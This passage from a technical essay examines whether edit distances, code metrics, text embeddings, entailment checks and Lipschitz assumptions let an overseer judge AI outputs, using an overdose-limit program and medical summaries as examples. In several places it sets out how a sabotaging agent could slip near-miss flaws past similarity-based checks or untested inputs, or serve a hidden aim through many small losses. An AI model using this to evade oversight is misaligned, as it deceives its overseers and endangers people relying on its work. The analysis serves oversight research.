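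Ren and colleagues added the data-flow part because they knew small edits could be serious. In their example, a function that should return the mean of a list returns the wrong variable. BLEU is still 95.47 and the tree match is still 100, but the data flow differs because the result now comes from another variable. The data-flow part doesn't help with the extra zero, since its graph tracks variables and the bug is in a number.

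### What follows for a rule based on distance

Let y\* be a good reference program, and suppose an overseer decides whether to accept a program y from d(y\*, y) alone. If d(y\*, y) = d(y\*, z), the overseer has to treat y and z alike, even if V(y) and V(z) differ. For example, adding a second space after the equals sign in `limit = 40` and adding a zero to the end of the number are both one-character edits, but only the zero changes the limit. A rule based on Levenshtein distance must accept both edited programs or reject both.

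Most such rules would accept everything within some radius. A radius of at least 6, which is needed to accept the renamed program, would also accept the extra zero. An unusual rule that rejected programs at distance 1 and accepted those at distance 6 would classify both correctly, but it would also reject the harmless extra space and accept `limit = 40000000`.

This matters less when researchers use a distance only to rank systems by their average score, as they mostly do with CodeBLEU. A system that usually writes programs like the reference probably gets more of them right, but a saboteur needs only one bad program that scores well.

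### How far scores follow the surface

The dose program may be an unusual example. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, tested CodeBLEU and three other scores on a wider range of code. They measured surface similarity as the average of a character-edit score and a syntax-tree score. For functional similarity, they ran each pair of programs on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs and counted how often the outputs matched.

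One of their examples checks whether a word is a palindrome by comparing its letters from both ends. Swapping "not equal" for "equal" in the comparison leaves a surface similarity of 0.99, and they put the functional similarity at 0. A one-line rewrite that reverses the word and compares it with the original has a surface similarity of only 0.48, but a functional similarity of 1. (The 0 must depend on the test inputs, because both versions of the loop correctly reject "abc". The altered one does so by comparing the middle letter with itself.)

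They also looked at pairs of programs that behave identically. A score that measured behaviour would be the same for all of these pairs, but all four scores rose with surface similarity, and the correlations ranged from moderate to very strong. Two of the four use language models trained on code, so the problem isn't limited to scores that count tokens.

Dristi and Dwyer then built a benchmark of 3,117 pairs in which appearance and behaviour diverge. The scores' average error was 0.47 higher on these pairs than on earlier test sets, an increase of about 158%. Because they chose the pairs to be misleading, the increase doesn't measure how often the scores would be misleading for ordinary code. In an experiment they describe as exploratory, adding such pairs to the training data of one model-based score reduced its error on unseen pairs by up to 85%, so some of the bias may be correctable.

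### A thousand small programs

If edits to programs usually had small effects, the dose program would be an exception and distance could still be a fair guide. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) is mainly about how well neural networks generalise when they write programs, but its supplement plots the two kinds of distance against each other in a language small enough to list every program.

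The programs are formulas with one input, x, built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. The researchers listed every formula with up to four operators and drew a stratified sample of 1,000. For each of the 499,500 pairs, they computed the tree edit distance and an output distance. The output distance is e / (1 + e), where e is the root mean squared difference between the two programs' outputs. It is 0 for identical outputs and approaches 1 as e grows.

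Many pairs with a small tree edit distance have an output distance near 1. For example, the formulas x + x and x − x differ in one operator, but the first doubles its input and the second always returns 0. Over inputs from −10 to 10, e is about 11.5, so the output distance is about 0.92.

The scatter also includes pairs with very different trees and identical outputs. The paper's example of equivalent formulas is √(x × x) and x, which are three node edits apart, but they agree only when x isn't negative. For x = −3, the first returns 3. Even in a language this small, whether two programs are equivalent can depend on the permitted inputs.

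The plot shows that both kinds of mismatch occur, but Voigt and colleagues give no correlation and no count of how many close pairs behave differently. The programs are also so short that replacing one operator out of four changes a quarter of a program's operations, while one edit to a thousand-line program could be in code that rarely runs. And e / (1 + e) reaches 0.9 when e is only 9, so the points near the top include both moderate and enormous differences. The plot is good evidence against assuming, without further argument, that behaviour varies smoothly with edits (a Lipschitz condition is one form of this assumption), but it can't be used to estimate how often a one-character edit makes a working program dangerous.

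A distance between outputs can also miss serious errors. For their main experiments, the researchers rescaled every program's outputs to have the same average and spread, because they cared about the shape of the curve. After this rescaling, the distance between x and x + x is 0. A program that recommended ten times the right dose would also be at distance 0 from the correct one.

### Removing the unchanged text

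The high scores for the extra zero come mostly from the unchanged tokens. A common similarity measure divides the edit distance by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. By this measure, the dose program has a similarity of 0.989 to the version with the extra zero and 0.939 to the renamed one. If the same lines are part of a 10,000-character file, the same edits give higher similarities of 0.9999 and 0.9994.

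*Excision Score* (Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues, 2025) shows that shared text inflates similarity scores whenever two people or models edit the same document. Suppose the original text is XY, where X is a long passage and Y a short one. The correct edit replaces Y with Z, but a model replaces it with unrelated text W. The overlap between XZ and XW comes from X, so as X gets longer, BLEU and the other usual similarity scores approach a perfect match. A model that returned the original unchanged would also score close to the maximum.

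They propose removing the shared text before comparing anything:

1. Take the original document, the reference edit and the model's edit.
2. Find the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in the same order in all three, and delete it from each.
3. Compare the remainders using SARI, a score from research on text simplification. It averages how well the model's edit matches the reference in what it adds, what it keeps and what it deletes.

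Suppose the task is to raise the hospital's limit from 30 milligrams to 40. The reference makes that change, but the model changes the limit to 400. The three versions of the program are otherwise identical, so only these numbers affect the score. The model gets credit for deleting 30 but none for inserting 400.

That describes the error much better than a score of 95.7 out of 100. But the renamed program also loses credit, even though its limit is correct, because it replaces a name that the reference kept. Gruzinov and colleagues say that an ideal score would ignore edits that don't affect meaning, and that theirs does so only in part, for instance when a block of code is in a different place.

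To test the Excision Score, the researchers asked nine language models to edit code and checked whether higher scores correlated with passing the tests. On HumanEvalFix, a set of 984 buggy snippets in six programming languages, the models produced 26,568 solutions, of which 45% passed. The correlation with passing was 0.643 for the Excision Score, 0.572 for SARI on the full text and about 0.51 for BLEU. When the researchers added 2,000 to 3,000 random characters to the start of every version, BLEU's correlation fell to about 0.45, while the Excision Score's didn't change because the method deletes the added text.

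Stretching out BLEU scores that are squeezed into a narrow range near the maximum would not make them predict the test results any better, because stretching or shifting a score evenly doesn't change its correlation with those results.

On a second set, CanItEdit, the measures did not differ significantly. The expected edits there cover about 21% of the code, compared with 5% in HumanEvalFix, so there is less shared text to remove. The advantage therefore appears where edits are small, which is also where near misses are most likely to go unnoticed. Even so, a correlation of 0.643 accounts for only about 41% of the variation in passing and failing. The method also needs an original document, so it doesn't apply to a program an agent writes from scratch.

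### Canonical forms

Another approach is to rewrite each program in a standard form, called its canonical form, and compare the results. If f is the rewriting procedure and d is an edit distance, the new distance between programs y and z is d(f(y), f(z)), which is a pseudometric.

A simple canonical form renames variables in order of first appearance, so `limit` and `limit_mg` both become `v0`. The program that differs only in variable names is then at distance 0 from the good program, and the one with the extra zero is still at distance 1, so the buggy program is correctly ranked as farther away.

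Other harmless edits need other rules. Paaßen and colleagues mention removing code that can never run and putting comparisons in a standard order, so that `dose > limit` and `limit < dose` become the same. Sporring and Larsen suggest turning recursive functions and other kinds of loop into `while` loops, and borrowing rules from compilers, which routinely rewrite programs without changing what they do.

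According to *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026), the plagiarism detectors JPlag and MOSS ignore layout, comments and variable names, so renaming variables doesn't lower their scores. But they can't detect similarity between programs that do the same thing with different structures. The maintainer of the chardet package cited a score of about 1% as evidence that new code was independent of the old, but the score showed only that the surface had changed.

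A distance that works well for detecting plagiarism can work badly for safety. As *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) points out, a plagiarism detector should recognise copied code even when someone has changed what it does. The dose program with an extra zero is a copy, so a plagiarism detector should put it close to the original.

A rewriting procedure can also remove too much. If it replaced every number with a placeholder, the distance between the good program and the one with the extra zero would be 0. The tree match in CodeBLEU has this problem because it deletes the tree's leaves. Paaßen and colleagues worry about a milder loss in teaching, where rewriting can remove stylistic differences that a tutor wants to comment on.

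Rewriting too little leaves most programs distinct. In one open-ended programming task that Paaßen and colleagues cite, over 90% of the programs that students passed through on the way to a solution occurred only once, and the number of distinct programs stayed high even after aggressive rewriting. Many of these programs were unfinished and probably behaved differently, so the figures don't show exactly how many equivalent programs the rewriting failed to match.

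### Why no procedure decides equivalence

Ideally, two programs would have the same canonical form exactly when they behave the same on every input. No procedure can compute such a form for all programs in a general-purpose language such as Python, if we ignore limits on memory.

To see why, suppose that someone had a procedure that could take any two programs and always say correctly whether they are equivalent. Let P be any program that needs no input, and run it at the start of the dose check, ignoring its output:

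```
def check(dose):
    P()
    if dose > 40:
        return "refuse"
    return "allow"
```

This program returns the same answers as the good one if P eventually stops, and returns nothing if P runs forever. Comparing the two programs with the procedure would therefore show whether P stops.

No procedure can determine for every program whether it eventually stops, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. If one could, we could write a program that applies the procedure to its own text, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong. A general test for equivalence would let us determine whether any program stops, so no such test can exist. There can be no perfect canonical form either, because we could then test two programs for equivalence by rewriting both in that form and checking whether the results were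 identical.

The same difficulty applies to most questions about what a program does. For example, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always say correctly whether it would ever allow a dose above 40 milligrams. (This is a case of Rice's theorem, from 1953.)

Any real canonical form must therefore keep some equivalent programs apart, merge some that differ, or fail to finish on some inputs. Gruzinov and colleagues recommend the first, using only rewriting rules known to preserve meaning. This is also the safer error for an overseer, because keeping equivalent programs apart causes unnecessary checks, while merging different ones can put a dangerous program at distance 0 from a good one.

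The theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but one can still prove that two particular programs are equivalent. If a program always stops and has few possible inputs, one can try them all. The dose program takes a whole number from 1 to 1,000, so checking it completely is trivial. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸, which is far too many to run. An overseer without a proof has to test a sample, and a saboteur who can guess which inputs the sample leaves out can put the flaw there.

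## How do measures of distance between texts treat a weakened argument?

Running a program on test inputs can reveal whether an edit changed what it does. Text can't be run, so measures of distance between texts compare the words themselves, numbers that a model computes from the words, or a model's judgments about which statements follow from others.

Very small edits can weaken or overturn an argument. The table below lists five such edits, followed by the harmless rewording of the trial sentence. The last column gives the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

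| Edit | Before | After | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualification | The drug reduced deaths in patients under 65 | The drug reduced deaths in patients | 0.75 |
| Changed quantifier | Most trials found a benefit | All trials found a benefit | 0.67 |
| Reversed negation | The drug is not safe in pregnancy | The drug is safe in pregnancy | 0.86 |
| Missing premise | She is 50 and her kidneys are healthy, so she can take it | She is 50, so she can take it | 0.58 |
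| Omitted counterexample | Three trials found a benefit and one found none | Three trials found a benefit | 0.63 |
| Harmless rewording | The drug reduced deaths in patients under 65 | Among patients younger than 65, the drug lowered the number of deaths | 0.36 |

By this measure, every damaging edit is closer to its original than the harmless one is. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same pattern in short software and clinical instructions. Reversed instructions had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the originals, while faithful rewrites had only about 0.06. Reversing an instruction usually means inserting or swapping one word, while a faithful rewrite replaces most of the words.

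Word overlap falls when a long passage is omitted, because many words disappear. But it gives "under 65" no more weight than any other two words. Jaccard similarity also ignores word order, so "the snake bites the tiger" and "the tiger bites the snake" get a perfect score of 1.

### Embeddings

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its training is meant to place texts with related meanings near each other. The usual comparison between two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity,

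cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It is tempting to use 1 − cos(u, v) as a distance, but that breaks the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the direct distance is 1, while the two legs of the detour add up to only 0.59. After scaling all vectors to length 1, the straight-line distance between them, √(2(1 − cos(u, v))), obeys the inequality and ranks pairs in the same order. On texts it is a pseudometric, because two different texts could have the same vector.

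An earlier measure, *BERTScore* (2019), embeds each word in its context, matches it with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. If someone drops "under 65", every remaining word still has a close match in the original.

Embeddings have particular trouble with negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces this to the way models, while learning, infer a word's meaning from the words around it. "The drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" tend to appear in similar contexts.

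*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports how three embedding models scored the similarity of short entries extracted from medical reports. They gave "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. The model trained on medical text gave the 0.96, and it gave a lower score, 0.92, to "Stage II cancer" and "Stage 2 cancer". The researchers still chose it as their main measure because they found that it matched the meaning of medical terms most consistently.

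Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested negation on a larger scale, using pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. A tool negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether embedding models placed that sentence closer to its negation or to its partner. The negation was closer in about 23% of cases for pairs rated between 0.8 and 1, and in about 52% for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8. For example, people gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.96 with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", but eight of nine models placed the first sentence closer to its negation, and the ninth placed it equally close to both.

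This is partly due to the human rating scale, which gives 0 to texts on different topics and 0.6 to texts that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information or leave it out. A model that matched these ratings perfectly would therefore put "The drug reduced deaths in patients" fairly close to the original. That suits a search engine, because people looking for evidence on the drug should find both favourable and unfavourable results, but not an overseer checking for a dropped qualification. Cao accepts that different tasks need different trade-offs and proposes giving more weight to the parts of the vector that respond to negation, but only when negation matters.

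Other kinds of change fool the models less often. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, started with a sentence and a paraphrase of it. They converted the sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changed one part of the graph, and generated an altered sentence from the result. They then counted how often 29 embedding models placed the altered sentence at least as close to the original as the paraphrase:

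- an opposite word: 31%
- an added or removed negation: 29%
- swapped roles, as with the snake and the tiger: 21%
- a removed detail: 10%
- a broader word, such as "animal" for "snake": 9%

The 10% for removed details isn't good evidence that embeddings detect dropped qualifications. Li and colleagues kept only altered sentences that a second model classified as contradicting the original with over 90% confidence. "The drug reduced deaths in patients" doesn't contradict the narrower claim, so this filter would probably have removed it. The models also did much worse on paraphrases with more varied wording than on those that kept most of the original words. The best score on a combined measure of accuracy fell from above 0.95 to 0.80, and 18 of the 29 models scored below 0.6 on the more varied paraphrases.

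### Numbers, quantities and "must"

A wrong number in a text is like the extra zero in the dose program. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) created 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer is that Alice owns 20%, and the wrong one is that she owns 5%. Thirteen embedding models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. With four-digit whole numbers, the average was exactly 50%. The best result for any model was 74%, on decimals such as 0.8.

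To pass this test, a model must distinguish the two numbers and also classify 20% as "over 15%". A model could fail the test and still give the two answers clearly different vectors. But an overseer checking whether a dose is above a safe limit needs this kind of comparison.

None of these tests has a separate category for quantifiers such as "most" and "all". The closest test is Frias's audit of a "drift guard", which checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. The guard approved any rewrite with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. It approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and the lowest similarity among them was 0.83. One replaced "Withhold the study drug" with "Administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and scored 0.96.

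A stricter threshold would not have helped much. On the separately written part of the test, a faithful rewrite outscored one that changed a quantity or unit only about 7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It outscored one that changed "must" to "should" 12.5% of the time, and a negated one 44% of the time. So changes of degree were harder to catch than reversals.

To make the test fairer, Frias then compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original. The two best of nine embedding set-ups placed the paraphrase closer to the original 79% to 90% of the time, while the one used in the guard was near chance. Some embeddings evidently contain the relevant information, but in ordinary texts the difference in wording outweighs it. These percentages are rough, because there were only ten pairs per condition and one person labelled them.

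Results also vary by language. COMET, a translation metric trained on human ratings, fell sharply when researchers negated sentences in Tamil and Telugu but stayed stable in other Indian languages, according to *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025). *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (2025) reports that sophisticated embedding models did no better than random vectors in a test that set reworded paraphrases against altered sentences with familiar wording. Training on synthetic examples of negation and hedging significantly improved one model's results on negation tests and left its results on general tests about the same, according to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*.

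### Two-way entailment

Text A entails text B if anyone who accepts A must also accept B. If each entails the other, they make the same claim, even if their wording differs. We can define a distance that is 0 when two texts entail each other and 1 otherwise. This distance is a pseudometric if the judgments of entailment are perfect. The harmless rewording is at distance 0 from the trial sentence, and the version without "under 65" is at distance 1.

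The direction in which entailment fails depends on what "patients" means in the shorter version:

- If it means "some patients", the original entails the shorter version, but not the other way round.
- If it means "patients of every age", the shorter version entails the original, but not the other way round.
- If it means "patients taken together", neither entails the other. A fall in total deaths could come entirely from older patients, and a fall among younger patients could be outweighed by a rise among older ones.

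A two-way check, which tests whether the source and the summary entail each other, detects the dropped qualification on all three readings. A one-way check, which tests only whether the source entails the summary, misses it on the reading "some patients". The one-way check also misses the omitted counterexample in the table, because "Three trials found a benefit and one found none" entails "Three trials found a benefit".

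People use one-way checks because a summary is supposed to leave things out. A two-way check rejects almost any summary shorter than its source. It gives the same distance of 1 to a summary that drops "under 65", one that drops the date the trial began, and one that reverses the result. Entailment can therefore show that a claim has changed, but not how much the change matters.

In practice, a model tests for entailment by labeling a pair of texts as entailing, contradictory or neutral. Frias tried one in place of cosine similarity. It ranked a faithful rewrite above a damaging one 83% of the time on the first set of instructions, but only 53% on the separately written set. The second set contained only 40 rewrites, and the uncertainty around the 53% ran from 36% to 71%, so the result doesn't rule out that other entailment models would do well.

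### True sentences that mislead together

A method that checks each sentence separately can miss a misleading text, even if it judges every sentence correctly. Suppose a trial found that a drug reduced deaths in patients under 65 but increased them in older patients, and a leaflet reads, "Patients of all ages took part in the trial. The drug reduced deaths in patients under 65. Most side effects were mild." Every sentence could be true and entailed by the trial report, yet a 70-year-old reader could easily conclude that the drug is at worst useless for her.

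*Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partially true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. Its example is the claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a 2023 census, which leaves out that the government would provide them. The fact-checking site PolitiFact accounts for such omissions by rating a statement "true" only if it is accurate and nothing significant is missing, according to the scale reproduced in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025).

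A reader needs to know the fuller story to recognise a significant omission. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tests whether models can detect misleading news previews, using stories whose full text can serve as the reference. An omission is also weak evidence of the writer's motives. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news into eight types. One type, simplifying a complex issue, was more common in real news than in fake news.

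### Advice that leaves out the important point

Suppose a patient writes that he has back pain, numbness around the groin and trouble urinating. The reply recommends heat, gentle movement and ordinary painkillers. This is reasonable for most back pain, but his other symptoms can be signs of pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine, which is an emergency. The reply's flaw is that it never tells him to go to hospital, so a reviewer who looks for a wrong passage won't find one.

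The reply is a near miss by edit distance, since adding "Go to an emergency department now" would repair it. But the overseer can't measure that distance without the repaired reply or the knowledge needed to write it. Pfau and Irving's example of research advice that leaves out overlooked problems has the same structure.

Medical benchmarks have begun to count omissions separately. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) assesses recommendations in consultations between doctors and specialists, and includes "do nothing" as a comparison to measure the harm from inaction. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) reports the results for 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. Their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The benchmark required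 12,747 expert annotations, which gives some idea of the work needed to establish what an answer should have contained.

*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omission and harm from bad advice separately for six models. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while four of the models scored below 0.5 for bad advice. The language model Opus assigned the scores and also had the lowest omission score, so the ranking of models is less convincing than the overall gap between the two kinds of harm.

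### Spin in medical abstracts

Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results support. It is common when a trial fails to show what the researchers hoped for. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found it in 53 of 93 abstracts of such trials. *“Spin” in wound care research* quotes a description by Boutron and colleagues in which spin can result from ignorance, unconscious bias or an intent to deceive, so it may be an honest mistake or sabotage.

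*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two versions of an abstract about a breast cancer trial with 400 patients. Both give the same main result, that any difference between treatment A and comparator B could easily be due to chance. The version with spin says that A "was as effective as" B, while the other says that it "was not more effective than" B. The spun version also omits the death rates, which were 35.4% with A and 33.5% with B, and concludes by presenting A as an additional option for patients. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two treatments are equally good, so "as effective as" claims too much. But a reader could also take "not more effective than" as proof that A has no advantage, which the trial doesn't establish either.

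This pair comes from a randomised trial by Boutron and colleagues (2014), *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. They took 30 abstracts of cancer trials whose main results were not statistically significant and rewrote each without spin, keeping the length within 25 words of the original and hiding the names of the treatments. Half of the 300 clinicians read an abstract with spin and half read one without, and all rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. Spin raised the average rating by 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

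The clinicians who read the spun abstracts seem to have been partly suspicious, because they rated the trials as 0.59 points less rigorous. They were also 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article. The published interval for the difference in rigor, −1.13 to 0.05, includes zero, which doesn't fit the reported P value of 0.034. The upper end may be a misprint for −0.05.

Readers without medical training may be easier to mislead. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin”*, patients and carers read news stories about drug studies, and spin raised their ratings of the benefit by 1.7, 1.8 and 2.3 points. The clinicians read different texts, so the comparison with them is only suggestive.

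Yun and colleagues gave the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts to 22 language models and asked the same questions. Spin raised the models' ratings of the benefit by 3.38 points on average, and every model was more affected than the clinicians. Part of this increase may be reasonable, since the versions without spin sometimes include unfavourable results that the versions with spin omit. But the clinicians read the same abstracts, and their ratings changed much less.

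Many of the models could recognise spin when asked. On average they classified 67% of the abstracts correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% correctly. Even models that were right more than 80% of the time gave clearly higher ratings to treatments in spun abstracts. The spin also carried over into the plain-language summaries the models wrote. Three models that rated those summaries gave the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 more points when the original abstract contained spin.

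Asking a model to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment reduced the average effect from 3.38 to 1.14 points. Telling it the correct answer reduced the effect only to 1.94. But telling it the correct answer worked best on a second set of 150 abstracts from other medical fields, for which GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin, reducing the effect from 1.99 to 1.05. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may be harder to mislead.

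## Can a small change in the action be assumed to change its value only a little?

Edit distances and embeddings put a program with an extra zero, or a claim without its qualification, very close to good work. Research on choosing among many actions often assumes that such cases don't arise, because actions that are close together have similar values. The usual form of this assumption is the Lipschitz condition. It requires a constant L such that, for all outputs y and z,

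|V(y) − V(z)| ≤ L · d(y, z).

Suppose V runs from 0 to 1 and L is 1. If a careful check shows that an output has a value of 0.9, then every output within a distance of 0.05 has a value between 0.85 and 0.95, so nobody has to check those. This would be very useful to an overseer who can examine one program thoroughly but not its thousands of variants.

The condition is reasonable for some choices. *Bandits and experts in metric spaces* (Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal, 2013) discusses a seller who has to set a price. A customer who thinks a song is worth $1 will buy it for 99 cents but not for $1.01, so a two-cent increase reduces the revenue from that customer to zero. But if customers have different limits, and no large group shares exactly the same one, the same increase loses only a few of them. The average revenue per customer then changes gradually with the price.

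### Searching without the condition

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses an action in every round and receives a random payoff whose average is the action's value. Regret measures how much the agent loses by not knowing the best action from the start. After t rounds, it is t times the best action's value minus the agent's expected total payoff. If regret grows more slowly than t, the average regret per round goes to zero, so in the long run the agent earns as much per round as if it had known the best action.

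With K actions and no other information, the best algorithms have a regret of about √(Kt) after t rounds, ignoring constant factors. For ten actions and a million rounds, that is about 3,000, or 0.003 per round. For a million actions and the same number of rounds, it is 1 per round, which guarantees nothing when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

With infinitely many actions, an agent may never find a good one. Suppose the actions are all the numbers from 0 to 1, and one of them is worth 1 while the rest are worth 0. Until the agent finds the good action, every payoff is 0, so it learns nothing about where to look next. Even if it chooses at random, only countably many numbers can have a positive probability of ever being chosen. The numbers from 0 to 1 are uncountable, so for any strategy, the good action could be a number that the agent will almost surely never choose. *X-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck,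 Munos and colleagues, 2010) cites the general result that, without assumptions about the payoffs, no strategy has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, t, on every problem with uncountably many actions.

### Trying a grid of actions

The Lipschitz condition makes the search possible. If L = 1 and the agent tries only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, every action between 0 and 1 is within 0.05 of one it tries. The best of these 11 actions is therefore worth at most 0.05 less than the best action of all. The agent can ignore the other actions and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on the 11.

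A finer grid would lose less but take longer to search. Let δ be the distance within which every action has a grid point. In D dimensions, the grid needs about δ^(−D) points, so the regret after t rounds is about

√(δ^(−D) · t) + δt,

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of finding the best grid point, and the second is the loss from ignoring the actions in between. The two are equal when δ = t^(−1/(D+2)), and the regret is then about

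t^((D+1)/(D+2)).

Kleinberg and colleagues prove this for any metric space if D is its covering dimension, which describes how quickly the number of small sets needed to cover the space grows as the sets shrink. For a line, a square and a cube it is 1, 2 and 3. The guarantee gets much weaker as D grows (the figures again leave out constants and logarithms):

| D | Exponent | Average regret after a million rounds | Rounds until the average is 0.1 |
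|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 10¹² |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 10¹⁰² |

For spaces that look alike at every point, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller exponent than the grid method, even though the grid method never samples promising regions more finely. Suppose, for example, that every number from 0 to 1 is worth 0.5, except in one interval of width 0.02, where the value rises to 0.51 in the middle. This satisfies the condition with L = 1. The interval could be in any of 50 places, and it takes on the order of 10,000 noisy payoffs to tell 0.51 from 0.5, so the search takes hundreds of thousands of rounds. In ten dimensions, there are about 10¹⁷ places to search.

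Kleinberg and colleagues call the payoff functions behind their lower bound contrived because they are constant over some distances and very steep over much shorter ones. Yet programs behave roughly this way. Rewriting every comment in the dose program does not affect its value, but changing one digit can ruin the program.

Programs don't have an obvious dimension, but we can estimate the size of the grid directly. Suppose the actions are all texts of 1,000 characters, with 100 possible characters in each position, and d is the share of positions in which two texts differ. For every text to be within 0.1 of a grid point, the grid would have to contain more than 10^1,600 texts. Leaving out gibberish would reduce this number, but probably not enough for an agent to search the grid.

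The condition can also hold without being useful. Under the discrete metric, any two different actions are at distance 1, so every value function between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition with L = 1. If there are infinitely many actions, the agent is no better off than without the condition. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that regret can grow more slowly than t only if, for any given size, however small, finitely many sets of that size can cover the space.

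These results also require payoffs that reflect V, at least on average. If the agent receives R instead, the same algorithms will find the output with the highest visible reward.

### Why a near miss breaks the condition

Let y be a good program of 1,000 characters, with V(y) = 1, and let z be the same program with one wrong character and V(z) = 0. If d is again the share of characters that differ, then d(y, z) = 0.001, so L has to be at least 1,000. With L = 1,000, the values of any two programs may differ by at most 1,000 times their distance. Two different programs are always at least 0.001 apart, and values between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1, so every pair of programs meets this condition.

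More generally, if a near miss at distance r from the good output loses value Δ, L must be at least Δ/r. The condition then constrains only pairs of outputs closer together than r/Δ, which equals r when the near miss loses everything (Δ = 1).

One such pair anywhere in the space is enough, because the same L has to work for all pairs. The number of rounds the search needs also grows as L^D. In two dimensions, raising L from 1 to 1,000 increases the number of rounds needed to reach an average regret of 0.1 from about 10⁴ to about 10¹⁰.

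Multiplying every distance by 1,000 would bring L back down to 1, but it would also put a program with one changed letter in a comment at distance 1 from the original. A useful metric has to keep harmless variants close to the good program and put the flawed one far away. Under such a metric, the flawed program is no longer a near miss. The same distance therefore can't support both the claim that a badly flawed output has a good one nearby and the claim that nearby outputs have similar values.

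It could use two distances, such as the number of character edits to argue that a repair exists and some measure of behaviour to bound the loss of value. This is consistent, but an overseer who knows only that two programs are a few edits apart still can't conclude anything about the difference in their values.

The conflict is much weaker for small losses. With L = 1, an output at a distance of 0.01 from a good one may be worth 0.01 less. That hardly matters for one task, but an agent that loses 0.01 on each of 10,000 tasks loses as much as one that ruins 100 of them. So smoothness doesn't rule out the kind of sabotage Pfau and Irving worry about, where an agent serves a hidden aim a little at a time.

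### Choosing a distance to make value smooth

The distance |V(y) − V(z)| satisfies the condition with L = 1 by construction, and any other distance that does so must be at least as large for every pair. But to compute |V(y) − V(z)|, the overseer would already need to know the true value of both outputs, so the distance would not help it infer either one.

Partial knowledge may be enough. Kleinberg and colleagues start from bounds on how much the value can differ between certain pairs of actions, and define the distance between any two actions as the length of the shortest route between them. Suppose that experts accept the following bounds for the dose program:

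- Renaming a variable doesn't change the value.
- Changing the limit by 1 milligram changes the value by at most 0.05.

The program that begins `limit_mg = 42` is then at distance 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 from the good one, so its value is at least 0.9 if the good one is worth 1. The program with the extra zero is at distance 360 × 0.05 = 18, which tells us nothing about its value. This is what we want. (Strictly speaking, a distance built in this way is a pseudometric, as Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2008), in *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces*, point out in a footnote.)

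A single wrong bound can make such a distance unreliable. If somebody adds the rule that inserting one digit changes the value by at most 0.01, the shortest route to the dangerous program has length 0.01, and the overseer concludes that the program is worth at least 0.99. Routes to many other programs also pass through the mistaken step. A saboteur who knows the rules needs to find only one such mistake.

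Some later algorithms that Kleinberg and colleagues survey estimate distances from the payoffs as they run. This makes sense for one of their main examples, a website choosing among thousands of banner ads, because the website records every click. A hospital, however, may never find out that a wrong limit caused a particular overdose.

### Smoothness only around the best action

Finding the best action doesn't require value to be smooth everywhere. Kleinberg and colleagues show that their "zooming algorithm" works under the weaker condition

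V(y\*) − V(y) ≤ L · d(y, y\*),

where y\* is the best action. The values of two other actions can differ by any amount, however close they are, as long as neither falls short of the best by more than this. The distance doesn't even have to obey the triangle inequality.

The algorithm keeps a list of active actions. Each has an average payoff so far and a confidence radius, which shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. In every round, with distances scaled so that L = 1, the agent does the following:

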